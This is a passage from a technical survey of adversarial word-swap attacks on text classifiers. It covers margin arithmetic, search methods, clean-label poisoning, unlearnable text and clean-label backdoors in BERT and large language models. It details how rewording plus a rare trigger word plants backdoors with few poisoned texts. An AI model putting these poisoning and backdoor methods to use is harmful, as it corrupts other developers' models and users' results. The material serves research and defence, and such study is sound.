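*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses the BODEGA score, which combines whether the attack succeeded, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, and edit distance into one number. This makes attacks easy to rank, but the score alone doesn't show whether an attack lost points for changing the meaning or the spelling.

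### How many words it takes to cross the boundary

For a linear bag-of-words classifier, it is possible to calculate the smallest number of swaps exactly. Such a classifier ignores word order and gives each word a fixed weight v. Its score for a text is a constant plus the weights of all the words:

z = b + v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(wₙ)

The classifier outputs "positive" when the score z is above zero. For a positive review, z is therefore also the margin M, the amount the score must fall before the output changes.

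Replacing the word wᵢ with a candidate c lowers the score by v(wᵢ) − v(c). Let dᵢ be the largest drop that any permitted candidate achieves at position i. Each word contributes its own separate term to the sum, so a swap at one position has no influence on a swap at another, and the drops add up. An attacker who may change k words does best to take the k largest drops. With the drops sorted from largest to smallest, the fewest words needed is the smallest k for which

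d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k > M

Suppose the margin is 2.0 and the available swaps lower the score by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. At least three swaps are needed, because the best two lower the score by only 1.6 in total, while the best three lower it by 2.1.

The score ends at −0.1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.475 for "positive", down from 0.88. An attacker who wants to push that probability below 0.1 needs a score below −2.2, so the drops would have to total more than 4.2. All four drops add up to only 2.4, so no permitted rewording can lower the probability that far.

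With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's. The attacker calculates k for each rival and takes the smallest. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) state the general problem in the same terms, as changing as few words as possible to make some wrong class score at least as high as the correct one.

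Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, used a search that follows this rule almost exactly. They altered images of text so that character-recognition software misread chosen words and passed the wrong text to a classifier. To choose the words, they found, at each position, the replacement that lowered the score most, sorted the positions by the size of the drop, and made the swaps in that order until the classifier failed. One of their targets was a bag-of-words model. If the model counts every occurrence of a word, their search finds the fewest swaps the candidate list allows.

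In another experiment, on newsgroup posts in four classes, the number of swaps depended heavily on the direction. Making the classifier label a space post as religion required changing 5.6% of the words, while the reverse required changing 33.9%. Both the margin and the available drops depend on the pair of classes, so an average perturbation rate over all classes can hide large differences.

### Why the drops don't add up in BERT

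BERT computes its representation of each word from the whole sentence, so the effect of one swap depends on the others. Two swaps that lower the score by 0.9 and 0.7 separately might lower it by 1.2 together if both words gave the model much the same evidence, or by 2.3 if each word had compensated for the loss of the other. With a margin of 2.0, the pair works only in the second case, and the separate drops aren't enough to predict which case applies.

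*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built around such interactions. The attack searches for a small set of words that preserves the classifier's prediction. It tests a set by keeping those words, masking others at random, and measuring how often the prediction stays the same. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserves the prediction more often than keeping any other single word, but the attack's required level is reached only when "character" is kept too. Liang and colleagues argue that attacks which score words one at a time miss such combinations and often select function words instead.

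The tests included BERT and two newer language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3. Both newer models were highly vulnerable when they classified texts from an instruction alone, with no training for the task, so the problem of choosing words isn't limited to BERT.

Results from Yoo and colleagues give an idea of how many unnecessary changes the simpler methods make. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with four searches that all drew on the same near-synonyms:

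- Ranking the words once, by masking each in turn, led to changes in 6.5% of words.
- Ranking them once, but also taking into account the best swap available for each word, brought this down to 4.4%.
- Measuring every possible swap again after each change brought it down to 3.4%.
- Beam search reached 3.2%.

The averages cover only reviews on which every search fooled the classifier, so the comparison is fair. The share of words changed falls most when a search measures what a swap can achieve, rather than how much the classifier relies on the word. Measuring again after each change accounts for interactions between swaps and lowers the share by another percentage point. Keeping several texts at each step, as beam search does, lowers it only a little further.

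In the same test, the genetic algorithm changed 5.1% of words and the particle swarm changed 6.6%. Both search over combinations, but neither ranks a version higher for having fewer changes.

### How many texts lie k words away

If each of n words has m possible substitutes, the number of texts with exactly k changed words is

C(n, k) × m^k

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For a 20-word text with eight substitutes per word and three changes, this gives 1,140 × 512 = 583,680. Adding up the counts for every k from 1 to n gives (m + 1)^n − 1, the total from the previous section.

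Most of those texts differ from the original in most of their words. For n = 20 and m = 8, a text drawn at random would have about 18 of its 20 words changed. An attacker who wants the original label to remain correct therefore searches only texts close to the original. A limit of four changed words leaves about 20 million texts, fewer than two in a trillion of the total.

Real words don't all have eight substitutes. Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.3 per word on SST-2 with word vectors and 11.0 with HowNet. If every word of a 17-word text had the average number, there would be roughly 24,000 texts with three changes using word vectors and 900,000 using HowNet. This difference helps explain why the longer candidate lists raised every search's success rate.

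Lee and colleagues point out that a ranked search, which fixes the order of the words in advance and settles each one before moving on, chooses among only n × m + 1 of the possible texts, or 161 for the 20-word example. Their own search can reach any combination of substitutions. It uses the classifier's earlier outputs to estimate how much each position matters, and treats a change at an influential word as a larger step than a change elsewhere.

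### How changes build up in a genetic search

The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues starts from versions with one changed word each. If two parents have a and b changed words, crossover gives their child (a + b)/2 on average. The child always has a changed word where both parents do, and has a one in two chance of having one where only one parent does. An individual child can have more than the average, up to a + b if the parents' changes are all at different positions.

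Mutation then adds one changed word if Perturb picks an untouched word, and none if it picks a word already replaced. If the search drew parents without regard to fitness, the average number of changed words would rise by at most one per generation, reaching at most 20 in the twentieth and last population that the search checks.

In a 100-word review, 20 changes is exactly the 20% cap that Alzantot and colleagues set, so the average version could stay within it until the search ends. The SNLI sentences are so short that their cap allows only about two changes. The average version can reach that number in the second population, and from then on many versions that fool the model will have too many changes to count as successes.

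Selection raises the number of changed words faster. Fitness doesn't penalize changed words, so versions with more useful swaps tend to score higher and become parents more often. In the previous section's example, two parents with one swap each would on average produce a child with two after mutation, but the child that crossed the boundary had three.

Zang and colleagues' swarm search slows further changes to a version by lowering its mutation probability as more of its words change. The probability is 1 − 2k/n, where k is the number of changed words and n is the total, so it is 80% when a tenth of the words have changed and 50% when a quarter have.

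GAversary, a 2026 genetic search by Singh and colleagues, starts each version of a text with up to five word swaps. It changed about 21% of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words, or about four words per review, and 12% to 13% in news items averaging 43 words, or about five per item. These counts are close to the starting number of swaps, so the starting population may account for most of the changes. A search that began with one swap might have fooled the classifier on some of the same texts with fewer changes.

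### Short texts and long ones

Alzantot and colleagues changed 14.7% of the words in IMDB reviews, which they had cut to 100 words, and 23% of the words in the nine-word SNLI sentences. The higher rate amounts to about two words per sentence, compared with up to 15 per review.

Zhao and colleagues attacked BERT on texts of four different lengths. The word counts in brackets are the perturbation rate times the average length.

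| Texts | Average length | TextFooler | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 225 words | 8.7% (19.6) | 2.3% (5.2) |
| Yelp | 129 words | 10.6% (13.7) | 4.3% (5.5) |
| Short film reviews | 19 words | 18.7% (3.6) | 9.6% (1.8) |
| SST-2 | 17 words | 17.2% (2.9) | 10.1% (1.7) |

An IMDB review is about 13 times as long as an SST-2 text, but TAMPERS changed only three times as many words in it. The margin rule suggests that this is because a long review has more positions to choose from, so its few largest drops are likely to be larger than those in a short one. There are also far more possible combinations in a long text. With eight substitutes per word, there are about 20 million ways to change four words in a 20-word text and 265 billion in a 200-word text.

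Song and Shmatikov found an even wider gap. They changed about 30% of the words in short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, but only 1% to 2% in longer IMDB reviews. This was despite a stricter test for the IMDB reviews, where the probability of the original class had to fall below 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the short reviews.

The short reviews went to the bag-of-words model and the long ones to a small neural network, so length isn't the only difference between the two. The swaps were also unusual in that Song and Shmatikov, who later used such texts to poison a classifier, allowed any replacement within two character edits, regardless of meaning. In one review, "fun" became "junk". Such swaps can produce larger drops than near-synonyms, so these rates can't be used to estimate what a clean-label attack needs.

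Published rates can also mislead because researchers usually average them over successful attacks, so a weak search that succeeds only on texts with small margins can have a low rate. When Morris and colleagues ran a faster variant of the genetic attack on an LSTM and 100 IMDB reviews, it changed 4.0% of words and succeeded on 73% of the reviews, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had reported 14.7% and 97%. The faster variant had a stricter fluency check, and some reviews that would have needed many swaps probably dropped out of the average.

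### Putting words back

A search that stops at the first change of class may have made unnecessary swaps. The simplest remedy is to test each swap by undoing it. GREATER-A restores the original words one at a time and runs the classifier again after each. It keeps the original word if the text is still misclassified and puts the replacement back if not.

On a linear bag-of-words model, undoing swaps would never help a search that followed the margin rule. In the example with drops of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, restoring any one of the three words leaves a total drop of at most 1.6, so the text returns to its correct class. Undoing swaps helps when the search ranked the words badly or when swaps interact, as they do in BERT.

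TAMPERS goes further, because it also lets the remaining replacements change:

1. For each content word, it tries every candidate and records the largest drop in the probability of the correct class. It then makes these swaps in order, largest drop first, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. This leaves K changed words.
2. It restores the changed word with the smallest drop.
3. It runs a genetic search over the remaining K − 1 positions, with ten versions and up to 100 generations, looking for a new set of replacements that still fools the classifier. Crossover and mutation act only on those positions, so the count can't grow.
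4. If the search succeeds, the perturbation rate has fallen from K/n to (K − 1)/n, and the attack restores the next word. If it fails, the attack returns the last version that worked.

Fixing the positions in advance also saves time. Zhao and colleagues measured 98 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 2,477 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. TAMPERS doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, because it restores words in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, when a different set of K − 1 positions might still have worked. TAMPERS and TextFooler also draw on different candidate lists, so restoring words isn't the only source of TAMPERS's advantage.

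Lee and colleagues do not fix in advance which word positions can change. Once their search has fooled the classifier, they restrict it to texts that are close to the current version and have fewer changed words. Each one that also fools the classifier becomes the new starting point, and the search ends after a set number of queries without improvement.

All of these methods tend to move the altered text closer to the classifier's decision boundary, though still on the wrong side, and a poisoner may want to keep the larger margin.

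### Caps on the number of changes

Most attacks also cap the number of changes in advance. In the library of Morris and colleagues, the genetic attack may change up to 20% of words, BERT-ATTACK up to 40%, and one greedy attack up to 50%. HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose swaps, may change at most two words, regardless of the text's length. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, may make at most 30 character edits.

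A percentage cap restricts the attacker mainly on short texts. For a 17-word text, the first three caps allow three, six and eight changed words. For a 225-word review, a 20% cap allows 45, about nine times as many as TAMPERS needed on average. HotFlip's two words are 12% of the shorter text but less than 1% of the review.

Alzantot and colleagues note that a higher cap on the number of changed words would raise the success rate and lower the quality of the texts. An attacker can also raise the success rate under the same cap by accepting worse substitutes. Zang and colleagues ran the genetic search against BERT on SST-2 with a cap of 25%, then kept the cap but loosened the limits on how far a substitute could be from the original word and how well it had to fit the sentence. The success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, while the share of altered texts that people still gave their original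 label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

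## What happens to a model trained on such texts?

The simplest way to poison a classifier with reworded texts is to leave their correct labels on, add no trigger, and let the developer train on them. The poisoner can then mainly hope to make the classifier less accurate, whereas adding a trigger to such texts can plant a backdoor, as in Gupta and Krishna's attack. Accuracy falls when the whole training set is reworded, but usually not when the developer also has some clean texts. Many researchers add reworded texts to the training data as a defence.

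### A label that contradicts the words

In the earlier invented example, a search replaced "funny", "clever" and "lovely" in a positive review with "comical", "crafty" and "cute", which lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.44. The gap between the correct answer and the prediction sets the size of the push on the weights. This gap is 0.08 for the original review and 0.56 for the reworded one, so the reworded review pushes the weights seven times as hard. If the search had continued until the probability was 0.1, the gap would have been 0.9.

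In a bag-of-words classifier, the push reaches every word in the text. That includes "comical", "crafty" and "cute", which the search chose because the classifier treated them as less positive than the words they replaced. Suppose that "funny" and "comical" occur in the training reviews as often as the second column says. A poisoner then swaps "comical" for "funny" in 50 positive reviews, and either replaces the originals or adds the reworded copies beside them. (These counts are invented too.)

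| Word | Before | 50 reviews replaced | 50 copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 100 positive, 50 negative | 50 positive, 50 negative | 100 positive, 50 negative |
| comical | 20 positive, 40 negative | 70 positive, 40 negative | 70 positive, 40 negative |

After the replacement, "funny" no longer helps predict the label, and "comical" has changed from a negative sign to a positive one. A negative test review that mocks a "comical" plot now scores higher for "positive", and a positive review that praises a "funny" script scores lower. If the poisoner adds the altered copies but keeps the originals, "funny" still predicts the positive label and the damage is smaller.

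The damage also depends on the search repeatedly choosing the same substitutes. Fifty reviews with fifty different substitutes would hardly change the count for any one word. BERT has no single weight per word, but it too learns most from texts whose labels it assigns a low probability.

### Song and Shmatikov's retrained classifier

Song and Shmatikov tried this in 2018 on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They first trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the toy one, on the original reviews. Their greedy search then altered some of the training reviews until the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell below 0.1. They replaced the originals with the altered reviews and retrained the classifier, repeating this with different shares of the training set. Accuracy on test reviews fell, but the paper shows the size of the drop only in a graph.

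The alterations were far too large for clean-label poisoning. Song and Shmatikov turned 300 of the altered training reviews into images, and in these the search had changed 87% of the words on average. It had needed to change only about 30% of the words to push test reviews below the same threshold. This may be because classifiers tend to assign higher confidence to texts they were trained on, so the search has to lower that confidence further.

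People see only a picture that looks like the original review, and the character-recognition software misreads it as the altered text. The label is correct for the picture but hardly for the altered text, in which nearly nine words in ten are different and the substitutes only had to be spelled like the originals. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about near-synonyms. Song and Shmatikov also searched against the same type of classifier that they later retrained, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

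### The strongest evidence comes from images

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every training image in CIFAR-10 and kept the labels. They used 250 gradient steps to change the images in ways that raised a trained network's error, moving no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A new network trained on these images got 6.25% of ordinary test images right, below the 10% expected from guessing. Training on clean images gave 94.56%. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so disturbing the images at random was not enough to cause the drop.

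The altered images might have been too unlike ordinary ones for a network to learn anything useful from them, or they might have contained real features of the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper, had already argued for the second explanation. It found that a network trained on altered images with the wrong labels can still do well on ordinary test images.

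Fowl and colleagues found the same in their poisoned data. When they relabeled each altered image with the surrogate's incorrect prediction, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. In another test, they altered every dog image so that the surrogate classified it as a cat. The new network then classified ordinary cats as dogs, because it had learned to associate the cat features hidden in the dog images with the label "dog". It classified 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly but only about 6% of the clean originals, which had in effect become adversarial examples for it.

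Mixing in clean data removed nearly all of the effect, and the poisoned images then did no harm but added little. With 10% of the images clean and the rest poisoned, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean images alone. With half the images clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% from the clean half alone.

Several conditions of this experiment do not hold for text. An image attack can go far past the decision boundary while the picture still looks the same, but a word search that goes as far may change the text enough to make its label wrong. The image networks also started from random weights, so everything they learned about dogs came from the poisoned images. BERT is pretrained on a large amount of ordinary English before it is trained on film reviews, and some of what it learned about "funny" and "comical" will probably survive the poisoning.

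### Poisoning a classifier that identifies authors

*UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, 2022) reports the closest test with text. The aim was to protect people who publish under their own names and also write anonymously. Anyone can train a classifier on the signed texts and use it to identify who wrote the anonymous ones. A publishing platform could prevent this by rewording the signed texts before releasing them.

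They use a ranked search with synonyms, which runs until a BERT surrogate names another author. The label stays correct in a way that a sentiment label may not, since an author's name remains true however many words the platform changes. Wang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the wrong author:

- *Any author*: the search stops as soon as the surrogate names anybody else.
- *Random author*: each text gets its own randomly chosen author as the target.
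- *Fixed author*: all texts by one person get the same target. To choose it, the platform runs the "any author" search on 100 of the person's texts and takes the most frequent wrong answer.

The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the reworded texts alone and tested it on unaltered ones. WJO contains opinion articles, and Enron contains company emails.

| Texts | Clean training | Any author | Random author | Fixed author |
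|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJO | 76.9% | 70.1% | 59.4% | 29.4% |
| IMDb10 (film reviews) | 98.7% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 39.0% |
| IMDb62 (film reviews) | 95.2% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 31.3% |
| Enron | 89.9% | 66.4% | 65.1% | 34.6% |

Training on text that only crosses the nearest boundary reduces accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points, far less than in the image experiment. A fixed target does much more damage, presumably because all of one person's texts then have the habits of the same other writer, and the model learns a consistent wrong rule. Fowl and colleagues saw a similar difference on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% when the attack could push an image into any wrong class, and to 1.45% when it pushed all images in a class toward the same wrong class.

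In a two-class task such as sentiment, each text has only one wrong class, so every attack has a fixed target. A poisoner who could replace all the reviews might therefore do more harm than the "any author" column indicates.

Wang and colleagues also mixed clean texts into the training data. When a quarter of the texts were clean and the rest reworded, RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb10 was 98.6% under the "any author" rule, the same as with no poison, and 97.7% under the "random author" rule. On IMDb62, both rules raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. They suggest that the reworded texts made the classifier more robust, though a difference that small may be chance.

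The "fixed author" rule still held accuracy on IMDb10 to 36.2% with three quarters of the training texts reworded, and to 58.0% with one quarter. The second result is surprising because most of the training texts still connected each author with their own unaltered style, and a much smaller share of clean images had cancelled the poison of Fowl and colleagues. Wang and colleagues explain it with a plot of BERT's vectors, in which one author's reworded texts form a tight group in a neighbouring author's area. The plot fits the result but does not explain why the clean majority has so little effect, and the finding needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

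### How the same texts can be a defence

Adversarial training is a common defence against adversarial examples. The developer generates some, labels them correctly and trains the model on them so that it learns to classify them. The poisoner nominally follows the same steps.

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic search to generate 1,000 adversarial reviews from the IMDB training set, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new classifier from scratch. It classified nearly all the added reviews correctly, yet the attack worked as well as before on test reviews. The classifier had apparently learned those 1,000 texts without learning to ignore word swaps in general. Alzantot and colleagues attribute this to the variety of changes the search makes. They do not report the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, so it is unclear whether the added texts lowered it.

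The added texts gave little reason to expect much harm, because the originals stayed in the training set and the added texts made up only 3.8% of it. The search also stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. In the test reviews that Alzantot and colleagues measured, this meant changing about 15% of the words. By contrast, Song and Shmatikov had removed the originals, required a confidence below 0.1 and changed most of the words.

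Of these differences, the presence of clean text seems to matter most. In the author experiment, leaving a quarter of the texts clean brought accuracy on IMDb10 back up from 74.5% to 98.6%, even though the other three quarters were still reworded under the same "any author" rule. A model trained on positive reviews that include both "funny" and "comical" can fit both by treating the two words alike, which is what a defender wants. If the reviews include only "comical", nothing in the data leads the model to keep treating "funny" as a sign of a positive review.

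How often the developer renews the adversarial examples also matters. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compared offline and online training on SST-2, IMDB and a set of yes-or-no questions. In offline training, the developer attacks a finished model once, adds the altered texts to the originals and trains a new model. In online training, the developer attacks the model at every training step, so that half of each batch consists of texts that are difficult for the current model.

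Offline training made the models only somewhat more robust. Adding four to eight random rewordings of each text did as well or better, and training was about ten times faster because it needed no search. Online training helped substantially more, but a poisoner can only do the offline version. The texts are difficult for the surrogate when the poisoner makes them, but the victim can learn them one by one, as Alzantot and colleagues' classifier did.

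*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a training method that computes an upper limit on the error that any permitted combination of word swaps could cause, and reduces that limit. Under attack, an IMDB classifier trained this way classified 75% of reviews correctly, compared with 35% for one trained with altered texts added to its data and 8% for one trained normally.

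Training on such texts can also make a model harder to attack while lowering its accuracy on unaltered text. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) generated new word-swapped texts in every pass through the training data. The attack succeeded less and less often, but on IMDB the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews gradually fell. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training was the best defence they tried against their own poison. It brought accuracy back to 83.01%, while none of the other defences reached 25%.

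### Texts that are too easy

Another way to spoil training data is to make each text easier to classify. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) describes a way to let people publish texts that nobody could usefully train on. The method changes one word per text to minimize the model's error on the correct label. When a model is already sure of the correct label, training barely changes its weights, so it learns little from the rest of the text.

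The method uses gradients to estimate how the error would change for every possible swap:

estimated change = (vector of new word − vector of old word) · gradient of the error

The method makes the permitted swap with the lowest value, trains the model for a few steps on the altered texts, and then searches again. On SST-2, the substitute had to be fairly close to the original word, but this limit still allowed "award-winning" for "charming". A stricter limit gave "lovely" instead, but hardly made the texts unlearnable. For AG's News and a question-answering dataset, Li, Liu and Gao dropped the limit because it made the search too slow.

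The swaps worked in all three tasks. On SST-2 and AG's News, the best ones came from the first round, when the model was still untrained. The substitute words in these swaps indicated the label. Positive and negative reviews shared no substitute words, and five words accounted for 87% of the swaps in positive reviews and 60% in negative ones. In one review, "humor and lightness" became "humor and commander-in-chief". A model can predict the label from such a word without learning what praise looks like, which leaves it unable to classify test reviews that lack the word.

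Li, Liu and Gao then got the same effect without the search, by ending every positive review with "!" and every negative one with "@". BERT learned which symbol went with which label within about 250 training steps, and its weights barely changed after that. When they marked only the World stories in AG's News, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of unmarked World stories and 93% of the other stories.

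Clean texts limit this method's effect too. When 95% of the SST-2 texts were marked, adding them to the clean 5% still raised the model's accuracy, but only by one percentage point, compared with six when the same texts were added unmarked.

The descriptions "too hard" and "too easy" are accurate only for the surrogate. The network that Fowl and colleagues trained on "hard" images learned them almost perfectly. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) compares the two kinds of poison, also on images, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. In both cases, the model finds a rule that fits the altered data and fails on ordinary data. The victim learns to connect features with the wrong class when the images were altered to raise the surrogate's error, and it learns a code that is absent from the test data when they are "easy". On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues measured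 6.25% accuracy after training on their own "hard" images and 19.85% after training on "easy" ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish such protection from accuracy-lowering poisoning mainly by its purpose. The data's owner is defending it, and the adversary is anyone who trains on it without permission.

### From BERT to large language models

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, object that the search of Li, Liu and Gao needs a model's weights, takes too much computing and had worked only with small models and a few thousand texts. Their own method, RegText, needs no model. It gives each word a score for each class:

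score = (strength of the word's association with the class) − λ · log₂(1 + number of occurrences)

The constant λ sets how strongly the score favours rare words. In film reviews, a famous director's name such as "Nolan" scores well because it appears mostly in praise but far less often than "good". RegText inserts high-scoring words at random places and leaves the labels unchanged. After fine-tuning on such data, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse on test texts than before fine-tuning.

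These results come from classification tasks, where a word can be tied to a label. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the older methods on six datasets of reasoning, reading, coding and medical questions. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, from 58.3% to 69.4%. Word swaps like those of Li, Liu and Gao lowered the fine-tuned score by 1.9 percentage points, and RegText lowered it by 1.8. Adding five random tokens to the end of each text lowered it by 2.7 points, more than either method did.

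TextCloak has a language model rewrite the questions and leaves the answers unchanged. Training rewards the rewriting model when a surrogate fine-tuned on its output does badly on clean questions, and penalizes it when the wording strays too far in meaning or fluency. Training on the rewritten questions lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by 17.7 points. Scores fell by 54.2 points on school science questions and 26.1 on medical ones, and these two datasets account for about three quarters of the total loss. The mathematics score fell by only 4.0 points.

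Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8% even when only 20% of the training data was rewritten science questions and the other 80% was clean questions from a similar dataset. This agrees with the "fixed author" result but contradicts most of the earlier results. Part of the difference may be that TextCloak bases its reward on measured harm to a fine-tuned model, whereas a word-swap search checks only whether the surrogate misclassifies the text.

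*To See is Not to Learn* (2026) applies the "too easy" approach to models that process images and text together, inserting a few chosen words into each text.

A large language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024), replacing words in those examples with chosen synonyms cut accuracy on SST-2 from about 90% to 18%. SST-2 has only two classes, so the model usually gave the opposite of the correct label. Giving the examples random labels only reduced accuracy to between 79% and 85%.

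## Why does text on the wrong side of the boundary strengthen a backdoor?

A trigger in a correctly labelled review is redundant unless the attacker first rewords the review so that the model no longer recognises its class. Turner and colleagues developed this idea for images in 2019. In 2023, Gupta and Krishna used it to plant backdoors in text classifiers, and *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (Tang et al., 2023) used it to mark a dataset so that its owner can detect unauthorised training.

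### How quickly the trigger gains weight

The toy classifier shows how much difference the rewording makes. Let w be the weight of "cf", starting at zero. Suppose that all the other weights stay fixed, and that the other words of a poisoned review give it a score of z₀. Each time training reaches this review, w grows in proportion to 1 − σ(z₀ + w). Adding up many small steps gives the amount of training the trigger needs to reach a weight of w:

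T = w + e^(z₀) · (e^w − 1)

Here T is the number of times training visits a poisoned review, multiplied by the step size. The term e^(z₀) is the odds of "positive" without the trigger. The earlier invented review of a "funny film" had a 0.92 probability of "positive", so its odds are 0.92/0.08 = 11.5.

Suppose the attacker wants to use the backdoor on a negative review with a score of −3. The trigger then needs a weight above 3, and the training required depends heavily on the wording of the poisoned reviews:

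| Poisoned review | Probability of "positive" without the trigger | Training needed for w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original wording | 0.92 | 222 |
| Positive, reworded until the class changes | 0.44 | 18 |
| Positive, reworded further | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Negative, relabelled as positive | 0.05 | 4.0 |

Rewording the review until it just crosses the boundary makes the classifier learn the trigger about twelve times faster. Rewording it further has nearly the same effect as flipping the label.

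In real training the other weights change too, so the model could learn that "comical", "crafty" and "cute" are positive and rely less on the trigger. But each of these words occurs in only some of the poisoned reviews, while "cf" occurs in all of them, so every poisoned review raises its weight. Clean negative reviews that contain "comical" also bring that word's weight back down, but no clean review contains "cf", so none lowers the trigger's weight.

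### Gradient starvation

Something similar happens in training without an attacker. Once a model has learned one feature that classifies its training examples, training does little to make it learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and analysed a case that closely resembles a plain clean-label backdoor. Every example of one class contains a first feature. A fraction of them also contain a second, which occurs in no other class and so identifies this one perfectly. The paper calculates that if a tenth of the examples contain the second feature, the trained network gives an example with only that feature at most a 72% probability of belonging to the class.

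If the first feature is praise and the second is the trigger "cf", the calculation describes a training set in which the attacker has added the trigger to 10% of the target class. In a real attack, the trigger must also outweigh the criticism in the test review, which counts against "positive" and is not included in the calculation.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proved more generally that when two features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained model's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights, but small experiments with ordinary networks showed the same effect. In one, the points of two classes lay in a plane, and a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them along the horizontal axis. A network with 500 hidden units then separated the classes by horizontal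 position alone. Longer training did not change this, nor did several standard methods of preventing a network from fitting its data too closely.

The theorem suggests that weakening the ordinary wording should make the model rely more on the trigger. But the theorem applies to a feature's strength across the whole training set, and a poisoner weakens the wording only in the poisoned texts. The backdoored model still learns what praise looks like from the clean reviews, so it stays accurate on ordinary text.

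An attacker can also strengthen the trigger without changing the rest of the input. *Checkerboard* (2026) does this for images by calculating a pattern designed to stand out against the normal features of the target class.

### What a network learns from the poisoned examples

Turner and colleagues tested whether an image network relies on the trigger. They altered 300 pictures of cars, 6% of that class in CIFAR-10, to make them hard for a surrogate network to classify, and then added the trigger. Throughout training, the victim network's error on these pictures was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the error stayed high to the end. The network had not learned to recognise the altered cars by their content, even though it recognised ordinary cars in the test set.

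As a result, the attack needed fewer poisoned pictures. With 75 altered pictures, or 1.5% of the target class, it succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. Without the alterations, the trigger had no useful effect below 300 pictures.

Poisoning too much of a class reveals the attack. When Turner and colleagues altered every picture in the target class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified ordinary test pictures of that class. This is gradient starvation in reverse, with the trigger crowding out the other features.

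### Gupta and Krishna's attack on text classifiers

Gupta and Krishna start with training texts from the target class. They run BERT-ATTACK, the search that ranks words by masking them, against a RoBERTa surrogate until the predicted class changes. In one example, the search replaces "extravagant" with "extreme". They then insert a rare word as the trigger, keep the original label and train a BERT victim on the poisoned data.

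Adding the trigger last makes sense because the surrogate was never trained on the trigger paired with a label. Including it in the search would not help, and the search might replace it. But a rare word can shift a classifier's score slightly even when the classifier has learned nothing about it, so inserting the trigger could move a text that has barely crossed the boundary back to the original side.

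The experiments used SST-2, MNLI and a set of Enron emails. MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, contains sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. For the Enron emails, the classifier separates spam from legitimate mail.

Label flipping needed fewer than 300 poisoned texts, while plain clean-label poisoning needed about 3,000 on SST-2 (5% of the whole training set), about 1,500 on MNLI, and more than 10,000 on Enron. Redundancy probably explains the Enron figure. An email contains many more words than a film-review snippet, and a classifier can usually identify spam from several of them, so a single extra word adds very little.

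According to the paper's abstract, rewording the texts first reduces the number needed to as little as a fifth. That would be about 600 texts on SST-2 (1% of the whole training set) and 300 on MNLI. Elsewhere the paper describes the saving as an order of magnitude, which would mean about 300 texts on SST-2 and 150 on MNLI.

The difference matters in judging how much an attacker gives up by keeping the labels correct. If the clean-label attack on SST-2 needs 600 texts, it still takes at least twice as many as label flipping, but if it needs 300, it takes almost no more. According to an appendix, about 1,000 texts is almost three times the number needed with a simple trigger, which implies about 350. That is roughly a ninth of the 3,000 texts for SST-2 but nearly a quarter of the 1,500 for MNLI, so both descriptions could be accurate for different datasets. Either way the saving is large, and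 it is close to or below the twelvefold gain in the toy calculation.

### Marking a dataset to detect unauthorised training

The owner of a public dataset may permit research and forbid commercial use, but has no direct way to find out what a company trained its model on. Tang and colleagues propose that the owner plant a backdoor, which they call a watermark, in the dataset before publishing it. A classifier trained on the data learns to associate a secret trigger with a target class, and the owner can later test a suspected model for this association.

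Label flipping would work badly for a watermark because it would give honest users wrong labels. It would also make the marked texts easier to find and remove, and the owner needs them to survive an ordinary search for outliers. Clean labels avoid the mislabeling, but the watermark is still a working backdoor, so anyone who discovers the trigger could use it against any classifier trained on the dataset.

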